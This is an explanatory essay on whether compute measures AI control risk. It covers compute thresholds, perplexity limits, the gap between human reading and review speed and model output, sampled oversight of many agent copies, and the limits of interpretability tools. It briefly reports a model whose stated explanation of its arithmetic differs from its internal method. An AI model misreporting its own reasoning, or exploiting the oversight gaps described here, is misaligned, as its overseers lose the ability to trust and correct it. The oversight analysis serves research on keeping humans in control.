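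Banerjee and Raju include hardware because it affects how complex a system's behaviour can be. They call the risk "application dependent" and do not regard computing resources as unsafe in themselves, so a very fast machine may be appropriate in a hospital and unjustified elsewhere. They give no formula for turning operations per second into a prior.

The prior also matters less as evidence comes in. CENTRY works with continuous quantities, but a simplified version with only two states, safe and risky, shows the effect. Suppose the program initially assigns a 40 per cent probability to a large cluster being in the risky state and 10 per cent to a small one. Each cluster then does something that is four times as likely in the risky state. By Bayes' rule, the probabilities rise to 73 and 31 per cent. After three such events, they are 98 and 88 per cent.

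If the hardware estimate exceeds its allowance, CENTRY can cut the system's memory or inference budget. Banerjee and Raju warn that behaviour alone may not reveal which part is responsible, so these cuts may not address the cause.

An argument from an online forum comes closest to a danger scale in operations per second. Its author rated computers by whether they could run a dangerously intelligent AI. He or she rated a Commodore 64 home computer, at 0.025 million floating-point operations per second (MFLOPS), as almost certainly safe and a Cray-1, at 160 MFLOPS, as probably safe. The author rated IBM's Watson, at 80 million MFLOPS, as probably dangerous and the ten fastest supercomputers as almost certainly dangerous. A Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, fell in between at 13,500 MFLOPS.

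The argument that the Commodore is safe depends on memory much more than speed, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words does not fit into 64 kilobytes. The argument for the Cray-1 is that people have had that much computing power for half a century without producing a dangerous AI, though this reflects what programmers knew as much as what the hardware could do. The levels rated "probably safe" and "probably dangerous" differ by a factor of 500,000. Because people can connect small computers, the proposal is to set any legal limit at least a thousand times below the danger line. Even a perfect version of this scale would show only which machines can host a very capable AI, not whether anyone could supervise it.

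### Does computing power track capability?

The laws and most of the control proposals depend on capability, so it matters a great deal how well training compute predicts it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using compute as a first filter. Developers can calculate training compute cheaply and estimate it before training starts, when precautions are still possible. Cloud companies can verify it without seeing how the model works. Developers who train with less compute to escape the rule will get a weaker model if they use the same methods, whereas they could easily make a model do badly on a particular test. The measure also spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated that a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost $7 million and a 10²⁶ FLOP run $70 million.

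They want the filter to trigger only light duties, such as notification and testing, and what happens next to depend on the test results. Regulators in other fields do something similar. US environmental officials check whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before they begin a full risk assessment. The EU imposes extra duties on online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users, although a platform with 44 million may be just as harmful.

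Heim and Koessler describe the connection between compute and risk as a chain:

training compute → loss → capability → risk

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and loss. The relationship between loss and ability is less regular, since some abilities seem to appear suddenly as loss falls, and on some tasks larger models did worse before still larger ones did better. How much risk those abilities create depends on who uses the model, who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Greater ability can increase some risks and reduce others, because a more capable model may make fewer mistakes. Heim and Koessler say nobody has the data to tell which effect is larger.

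If compute is connected to risk only through a chain of three links, each with a correlation of 0.8, then in the simplest statistical model the correlation between compute and risk is 0.8³, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for about a quarter of the variation in risk. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how compute can be a rather weak guide to risk even when every link is informative. Estimating control risk also requires information about the system's access to the world and the people supervising it.

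Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, thinks that compute thresholds are a mistake. As Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, summarises her argument, the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor always in the same direction, and it leaves out what people do with a model after training. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, an open model of 2023 with 180 billion parameters, which did worse on common benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3 8B, released seven months later with 8 billion. At six operations per parameter per token, their training compute was roughly

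Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion tokens = 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion tokens = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The better model used about a fifth of the training compute, and needs about 22 times less computation for each token it writes.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds. A filter does not have to rank models correctly, as long as few dangerous ones get through. Even Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* acknowledges that training compute is quantifiable and that outsiders can verify it. This seems a good defence of a filter in the year regulators set it, but someone has to keep changing the threshold for the filter to go on working. The argument is a much weaker defence of using compute to judge an individual model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) suggests one such use, in which courts might treat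 compute as an indicator that harm was foreseeable.

### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

Researchers at Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Take a model that needed exactly 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, when Biden signed the executive order. By December 2026, 37 months later, a developer could match it with

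10²⁶ ÷ 2^(37 ÷ halving time in months)

| Halving time | Compute needed in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 8 months | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 5 months | 6 × 10²³ FLOP |

In every row, the new model falls below the Californian threshold, and at the central estimate it also falls below the European one, though it can do everything the original could. The estimate covers models from 2012 to 2023, so the calculation assumes that progress continued at the same pace afterwards.

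More recent evidence suggests that progress has continued. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35 per cent on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. This probably overstates the fall in training compute, because developers often train small models on more text, as Meta did with Llama 3. Puri also warns that some developers tune their models to the benchmarks. Still, even if the compute needed for a given capability only halved each year, a compute threshold would need frequent revision.

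A fixed threshold also covers too many developers over time. According to Heim and Koessler, the computation that a dollar buys for machine learning doubles about every two years, so more and more small developers can afford to cross the threshold. The regulator ends up missing models as capable as the ones it first worried about while imposing paperwork on companies it meant to exempt. Lowering the threshold would catch more of those models but also burden more of those companies. Al Ramiah and colleagues would accept this tradeoff and let regulators adjust the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute.

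There may be no good place to set a computing limit. Puri simulated disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns run on small models, and estimated that ten of NVIDIA's V100 chips, an old model sold second-hand, would be more than enough for any of them. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or transcribing calls took more computation than the campaigns did, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop that work. These are cases of misuse rather than of AI escaping human control, but the same difficulty applies, since regulators cannot tell from the number of operations what they are for.

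Developers can also make a model more capable after the computation that a law counts. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 5 per cent of attempts, and a program can recognise a correct solution. With 60 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. This multiplies the compute used to run the model, called inference compute, by 60 but adds no training compute. Ansari gives a hypothetical case in which a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once takes only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. The European rules and the revoked American rules set no threshold for inference compute, and the two state laws count only training compute.

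Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the computation used in the main training run, leaving out fine-tuning and other later training, partly because these usually added only about 1 per cent. The EU and California count the later training too, which now looks like the better choice. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, its chart showed about as much computation going into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, as into the main run.

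### Perplexity as a rival measure

On 30 November 2026, The Next Web reported a proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. As a yardstick, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

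perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p is always one in eight, the perplexity is 8, and the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

The exponent is the loss from Heim and Koessler's chain, so Pachocki's measure doesn't depend on the link between compute and loss. This deals with the problem of better algorithms, because a company that reaches the same perplexity with a tenth of the computation still faces the same limit. But regulators lose some of the advantages of compute. Before training, they can only predict a model's perplexity, and to compare two models they need the same test text and a correction for differences in how the models divide it into tokens.

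Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and lead author of an influential 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is probably the most serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company at its perplexity limit could keep making its model more capable.

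Perplexity, like training compute, is a limited measure of control because it doesn't depend on how a model is used or supervised. A model's score is the same whether it answers questions in a chat window or has the authority to move a bank's money, and whether a trained analyst or nobody is watching it.

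## How does human checking speed compare with machine speed?

Aguirre's slow executive lives at one fiftieth of his company's speed, a ratio Aguirre chose for the story. Finding the real ratio requires a common scale for people and computers. Researchers have tried estimating how much computation the brain does and measuring how much a person types, reads or checks per second. Which is faster depends on the scale used. By computation, one person is more than a hundred times faster than a leading open model running one conversation, but the model writes about fifteen times faster than the person can read.

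### How much computation does the brain do?

The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, reasons that each of the retina's million output fibres reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot-vision program needs around 100 instructions for one such detection, so

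100 instructions × 1 million detections × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁴ instructions per second. (An instruction isn't quite a floating-point operation, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.) Moravec checks this estimate against Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, in the paper *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Deep Blue ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the whole-brain estimate. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply only a fraction of his brainpower to something as strange as chess.

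The most thorough attempt since then is by Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, gives most weight to counting signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, which connect at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks the average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals crossing synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, the brain's work takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. His other methods give different ranges:

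| Method | Calculation | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's retina | 10⁹ × 100,000 | 10¹⁴ |
| Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals × 1 to 100 FLOP | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Neural networks that imitate the retina | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ × 1,000 to 1 million | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Image-recognition networks set against the visual cortex | 10¹⁰, scaled up for accuracy and brain size | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
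| Energy limit | the brain's 20 watts ÷ the least energy that erasing bits requires | at most about 7 × 10²¹ |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He isn't a neuroscientist and asks readers to treat all these numbers as uncertain. Even the energy limit isn't certain, because the brain may not perform anything resembling a FLOP.

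The retina shows why the estimates differ so much. Moravec's estimate of 10⁹ covers detecting edges and movement, but the retina also anticipates motion and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the firing of its output cells use at least 10,000 times as many operations as Moravec estimated, though that may be far more than the task needs. The brain is also a thousand to a million times "bigger" than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Depending on the figure used for the retina and the factor used to scale it up, retina-based estimates for the whole brain range from 10¹² to 10²⁰.

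Estimates also depend on whether the aim is to do the brain's tasks or to copy the brain. Carlsmith compares his approach to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge there, but a better design might need far fewer. For copying the brain, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a 2008 roadmap whose figures run from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on how much biological detail a faithful simulation needs. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ as a working figure but notes that the question has "no canonical answer".

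Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computing power, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is well above what any single copy of a current model uses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, a Chinese open model, uses 49 billion parameters per token and writes 78.1 tokens a second, according to the newsletter item *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*. At two operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 7.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than a hundredth of Carlsmith's figure. But people can't redirect the brain's capacity to checking a computer. However much computing the brain does, it goes into seeing, moving, remembering and following speech, and a person still needs several seconds to multiply 23 by 17. For questions of control, it makes more sense to measure what people get done.

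### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put human throughput at about ten bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Their main example is a skilled typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

English carries only one bit per character because most of its letters are easy to predict, whereas a free choice among 26 letters would carry 4.7 bits. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down drastically when they have to copy random letters. To explain the figure another way, Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that a typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and picking one of 1,000 takes ten yes-or-no questions.

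The measure counts only differences that matter to the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, hitting a different key changes the text, but hitting the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes does not.

Zheng and Meister find rates of around ten bits a second in very different activities. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first studies it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion takes in 65 bits at nearly 12 bits a second. People memorise binary digits at about 5 bits a second and a shuffled pack of cards at 18. But the table also gives 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so ten is only an order-of-magnitude figure. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated a lower rate, 3 to 4 bits a second, from a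 laboratory test of how fast people can select and prioritise information.

Zheng and Meister argue that people can always point their eyes at whatever detail they want next, which gives many the illusion of taking in far more than this at a glance. They discuss an artist who paints whole cities from memory after a helicopter flight. Even if he recalled 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, that would be 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits a second.

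A better objection is that the figure leaves out what people do without thinking. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks but said the rates could be much higher if unconscious tasks such as walking were counted. This matters a good deal for theories of the brain but probably less for supervising machines. An experienced operator may sense that something is wrong before being able to say what, but deciding what to do about it is a conscious task.

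People also can't make up for thinking slowly by thinking several things at once. Chess grandmasters would benefit from examining many lines of play in parallel, but they still go through them one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between what the senses take in and what people do with it would be less puzzling if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't.

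### Reading and reviewing

The human rate of ten bits a second should be compared with the machine's output rather than its FLOP/s, which measures arithmetic instead of information. At about three-quarters of an English word per token, the DeepSeek model writes 3,500 words a minute.

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300. So the model writes about fifteen times faster than an average adult reads. In Zheng and Meister's units, 238 words a minute is about 20 bits a second. They give 28 to 45 for reading, which is probably too high because it relies on an older review from a time when researchers overestimated reading speed.

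Training people to read faster won't close a gap of that size. The eye moves across a page in jumps, stopping about four times a second and taking in seven or eight letters at each stop, which allows roughly 280 words a minute. Brysbaert cites earlier work showing that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Reading to remember may be slower. The reading researcher Ronald Carver estimated 200 words a minute for someone preparing for a multiple-choice test and 138 for someone memorising a text, though Brysbaert finds no evidence that people have distinct reading speeds for different purposes, beyond the difference between reading and scanning.

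Checking takes longer than reading. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, 371 and 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Developers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or fewer found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two-thirds of those in their designs, so they still missed a good share. An article on CMCrossroads, a site for software engineers, recommends limiting how much people review at once, because the number of defects found per thousand lines dropped sharply when they reviewed more than 200 lines at a time. Tired reviewers seem the likelier explanation, though long changes might simply contain fewer errors per line.

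If a line of code takes ten tokens and the DeepSeek model wrote nothing but code, it would produce about 28,000 lines an hour, enough to occupy 140 reviewers working at Kemerer and Paulk's rate. Real agents spend much of their output on reasoning and abandoned drafts, so they produce less code than this, but still enough to strain human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that at one firm that used AI to speed up programming, the share of code changes with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent.

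### Checking every operation by hand

Nobody who reads a model's output is checking the computation behind it. Suppose a person could verify one operation every second, without sleep or mistakes. This is generous, as anyone who has done long multiplication will know. To check a single second of work by a machine that runs at one MFLOPS would take

1,000,000 operations ÷ 1 per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or 11.6 days

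The language model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a person checking one operation per second would need about 6,300 years to check a single token, or about 28,000 years working 2,000 hours a year. If people divided the work, keeping pace with the one-MFLOPS machine would take a million of them. Keeping pace with a single conversation at 50 tokens a second would take 10¹³ people, more than a thousand times the world's population.

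Computers became too fast for people to check step by step very early. A person can check about one operation a second, which is a millionth of one MFLOPS. Moravec puts the first electronic computers at a few thousand calculations a second, and at 3,000, a person would need 50 minutes to check each second of running time. The CDC 6600, the iPhone and Colossus 2 are all far faster than a person can check. Step-by-step checking had failed before any machine reached one MFLOPS, so no threshold at or above that speed can mark the point where it fails.

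A complete check would also answer the wrong question. When a language model writes something false, the multiplications behind it are normally all correct.

People have kept control of computers by checking something much smaller than the computation, such as a summary, a rule or a result. A bank that handles a million payments overnight compares the total it took out of accounts with the total it paid in. That comparison catches any error that makes the totals differ, but not a payment of the right amount to the wrong person. The bank can also hold every payment above a certain size until a clerk approves it, and customers check their statements. None of these checks takes longer if the bank buys a faster computer to process the same payments. The time they take depends on what can go wrong and whether somebody has found a short test for it.

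### Speed, size and copies

FLOP/s is a poor guide even to how much output a reviewer will face. For a language model it is the product of three quantities that affect the reviewer differently:

FLOP/s = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy × number of copies

A copy here is one stream of work, such as a conversation or an agent's task. Copies are harder to count than chips. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) notes that one model on one cluster might talk to users as a hundred different virtual friends, and he counts the friends rather than the hardware. A supervisor has reason to count each conversation separately too, since each can go wrong in its own way.

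Extra arithmetic mostly buys more copies and not faster ones. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, explains why. To write a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes much longer than the arithmetic does. Once the chip has fetched a parameter, though, it can use it for many people's requests together. In Erdil's simplest case, with short conversations and a model that fits on one chip, adding requests slows nobody down until their number reaches

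bytes per parameter × FLOP/s ÷ (2 × bytes fetched per second)

An H100 chip can do 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8 bits (one byte) per parameter and fetch about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second from memory. Each token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so the chip can process about 295 conversations at once before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. Running a single conversation would leave more than 99 per cent of its arithmetic capacity unused.

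Spreading one copy over several chips speeds it up, because each chip fetches only part of the model. But the chips must exchange results in every layer, which takes longer with more chips. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers at 16 bits, Erdil's simplified formula gives a top speed of about 240 tokens a second on 26 H100s. With four times as many chips, and so four times the FLOP/s, it gives about 160. Better wiring between the chips would reduce this slowdown, and newer or specialised chips are faster, but on any given hardware a copy has a maximum speed that buying more chips can't raise. The fastest models also tend not to be the most capable. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* had Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 at the top for speed, and Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 at the top for intelligence.

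The following systems all perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The last column assumes that each reader manages 238 words a minute.

| System | Active parameters | Tokens per second per copy | Copies | Readers needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very fast copy | 10 billion | 5,000 | 1 | about 950 |
| One large, slow model | 10 trillion | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Thousands of slow copies | 10 billion | 2.5 | 2,000 | about 950 |

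The very fast copy, which is too fast for the ordinary chips Erdil studied, gives a reviewer no time to react. If she needs ten seconds to notice a problem and press the stop button, it writes another 50,000 tokens, which would take her more than two and a half hours to read. Dividing the text among 950 people would help only somewhat, because each would read a fragment of an argument without having seen what came before. The reviewer has to set limits in advance or make the system pause at points where a person can catch up.

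The large model writes 225 words a minute, a little below average reading speed, so one person could read every word as it appears and stop the model in mid-sentence. Judging whether the output is right takes longer. If the model is writing code at ten tokens a line, it produces 1,800 lines an hour, nine times the rate at which a person can review code carefully. If the model's size lets it take on harder problems, the reviewer may also need to be a specialist.

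Each of the 2,000 slow copies writes about 110 words a minute, so a reviewer could easily follow any one of them. But people attend to one thing at a time, and an eight-hour day allows her only about 14 seconds per copy, so she has to take samples. If 15 per cent of the copies have a fault, a random sample of 20 will include at least one faulty copy 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.85²⁰), and she will find it if she recognises the fault. If only one of the 2,000 is faulty, the same sample will include it 1 per cent of the time. Copies of one model tend to share weaknesses, which makes sampling more informative but also lets the same mistake happen in many places at once.

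Developers already work in something like this last situation. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They quote Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, on the stage of automation the company is moving towards, in which hundreds to thousands of agents run while people "monitor by exception". These people look only at what an automatic check has flagged.

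## Does more computation make a system's internal working harder to understand?

More computation does not always make a system's internal working harder to understand, so computing power is not a reliable measure of how little people understand it. Reviewers judge a language model by its output because most of its internal processing is still unreadable, but a traditional weather simulation stays understandable as its computation grows. The program divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them, a few minutes of simulated time per step. Halving the length, width and height of the boxes gives eight times as many, and the steps usually have to be half as long, so the program does about 16 times as much arithmetic. It still applies the same equations, and a meteorologist can still find the lines that handle evaporation. The people who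 wrote the program know what each operation is for, even though nobody could work out tomorrow's storm in their head.

A trained neural network can be hard to understand even when it uses far less computation, because its parameters come from training and nobody writes its rules. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those parameters do.

### A network that adds on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a single-layer network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112. The network starts again at zero after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Going by its dimensions, it has about 227,000 parameters and uses roughly a million operations per answer, which the CDC 6600 could do in less than half a second. Working out how the network adds still took "significant amounts of manual effort".

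The network turned out to add by rotating around a circle:

1. It converts each input into a position on the circle. For the number a, it stores cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.
2. It combines the two positions into the position of the sum, using the school formula cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its counterpart for the sine.
3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.
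4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores.

One value of k would not be enough. With k = 14, the right answer scores 1, but an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to almost one full turn. If all five values count equally, the right answer scores 5 and this wrong one scores 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the inputs increased. This pattern could be a by-product, so they altered the network to test whether it mattered. The network has 512 neurons, units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on the result if it is positive. When the researchers replaced 433 of them with simple formulas, each built from one of the five frequencies, the network's error rose by only 3 per cent. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the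 output made the error much larger, while removing everything except the five cut it by 70 per cent. The last result is the most convincing, because if the five frequencies left out something important, removing everything else should have made the network worse.

After about 1,400 passes through its training examples, the network had memorised them but did badly on sums it had not seen. It then gradually built up the clock method, and by about 14,000 passes it had lost the memorised answers and could add nearly any pair. A penalty on large parameters seems to have driven the change, since the clock method needs smaller ones. The network performed the same number of operations per answer at both points. Only the later version, which had received ten times the training compute, is simple enough for a person to describe in four steps.

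Networks that use equal amounts of computation may use different methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits (parts of a network that carry out particular jobs) for modular addition. An explanation of one small network may therefore not fit another of the same size.

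### Tracing an answer through a language model

Nanda and colleagues could try every possible input because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, but language has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Single neurons in a language model are also hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers suspect that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons. Most current methods therefore begin by looking for features, which are units that each represent one recognisable concept.

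Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic does this:

1. The researchers run the model on billions of tokens of text and record what goes into and comes out of its neurons.
2. They train a second network to reproduce those outputs. It has up to 30 million features, but a penalty in its training makes it use only about a hundred of them for any one token.
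3. They read the passages in which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "Texas".
4. They put the features in place of the neurons, which gives a replacement model. For the prompt they want to study, they add correction terms to make its results match the original exactly. They also hold fixed the model's attention, the mechanism that decides which earlier tokens to draw information from.
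5. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. The contribution is the feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. Because of the choices in step 4, the contributions simply add up.
6. They discard the weak contributions and group similar features by hand, which leaves a diagram that a person can follow.
7. They turn features up or down in the original model and see whether its output changes as the diagram predicts.

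The last step is essential because the diagram describes the replacement, which might reach the same answer in another way.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model of the time. They gave it an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it correctly completed with "Austin". The diagram contained both a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin, consistent with memorisation, and a route through features for Texas. To test the second route, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". That result is hard to explain unless the model was using the state as an intermediate step.

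The same work shows how a bigger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum, another works out its last digit, and the model combines the results. Its written explanation instead describes carrying the one.

### What tracing costs and what it misses

Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the diagrams covered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that understanding one circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words.

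Each diagram explains one output token. At three hours per diagram, explaining every token of a 1,000-token reply would take 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. The DeepSeek model that writes 78.1 tokens a second would produce that reply in about 13 seconds. People don't need to explain every token, but choosing which ones to explain requires knowing which ones matter.

More hours would not fix the failures that come from holding attention fixed in step 4. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The diagram traced the letter B back to a feature that is active after a "B" option, but left out how the model had identified 1945 as the right year, because that step happened through attention. The researchers suspect that this happens on a wide variety of prompts.

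Other failures come from the correction terms, which have no interpretation and stand for whatever the features did not capture. In one test, the researchers scrambled the spelling of a request for a program to search for passwords, and the model refused. The diagram for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of correction terms, so nobody could trace what caused the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people who want to misuse a model often write strange prompts on purpose.

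The diagrams also show only active features, although an inactive feature can matter as much. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model invents facts about an unfamiliar person, a researcher has to find out why the default features were inactive, but the diagram doesn't show them.

Using more features helps with some of this, but the more accurate explanation may be harder to read. A larger set reproduces the model better, although the largest one for an 18-layer research model still matched the model's next token only half the time in a test that left out the easiest tokens. Larger sets also split concepts more finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less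 general as the set grew.

### Interpretation by AI agents

People don't have enough hours to do all the reading, so the obvious response is to have AI systems do it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the standard procedure. One language model reads passages that activate a feature and proposes a description, such as "Python code that reads or writes files". A second model sees only the description and predicts how active the feature will be on new text. The closer its predictions are to the real activity, the better the description scores.

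Newer systems also choose their own experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents an autonomous agent that can both explain a language model's features and find new ones, and tentatively describes it as the first. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested agents on circuits that had already been located, such as one in a two-layer network that tracks what fraction of the tokens so far have been "x". The agents produced useful explanations, though no underlying model was best at everything. Difficulties in designing good tests and running the code correctly also limited how reliable the results were, and coming up with hypotheses did not seem to be the main bottleneck.

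Interpretability agents are hard to evaluate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) had an agent repeat six circuit analyses that human researchers had published. The agent's explanations seemed to agree with the human ones, but a closer look revealed problems in the evaluation. An agreement score alone cannot show whether the agent worked out an explanation or guessed well, and the agent may even have seen a published analysis in its training data.

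Barez and colleagues cite a finding that current tools for reading a model's internal activity give agents investigating the model no clear advantage over just sending it prompts and studying the replies. They treat this as an open problem. So far, automation has done more to speed up the analysis than to show that looking inside a model works better than testing it from outside.

Barez and colleagues also propose that people check a random sample of the explanations, such as 5 per cent. With 30 million features, that is 1.5 million explanations. At a minute each, checking them would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one person working full time. A smaller sample would be enough to estimate the overall error rate, but it would probably miss a rare and dangerous feature with a harmless-looking label.

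### Does scale make models harder to interpret?

Few studies vary scale and measure what happens to interpretability. The most direct is by Guide Labs, a company that builds models meant to be interpretable from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained models across a thousandfold range of compute. Two of their four model families had an extra module that passes predictions through concepts with names people can understand. The researchers had labelled the training text with a library of more than 33,000 such concepts. They then measured four things:

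- how accurately the module recognises concepts
- how cleanly it separates the named concepts from everything else
- how much of each prediction passes through it
- how well its concepts match their names, on a scale of 1 to 5

All four improved with training compute in both families. The module was also small, taking up 4 per cent of the 8 billion parameters in the largest model. That model scored within about 10 per cent of the average for similar open models trained on 2 to 16 times as much compute.

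Compute alone accounted for about 50 to 75 per cent of the variation in the measures. Considering model size and the amount of training text separately raised this to 62–94 per cent. Larger models were better at recognising and separating concepts, while models trained on more text had concepts that matched their names better. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ in readability, depending on how the developer divided that compute between model size and training text.

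The company tested its own design with its own measures, and the results do not apply to ordinary models, which lack this module. None of the four measures tests whether a person who studies the model can predict what it will do. Still, the results are good evidence that opacity does not have to rise with compute.
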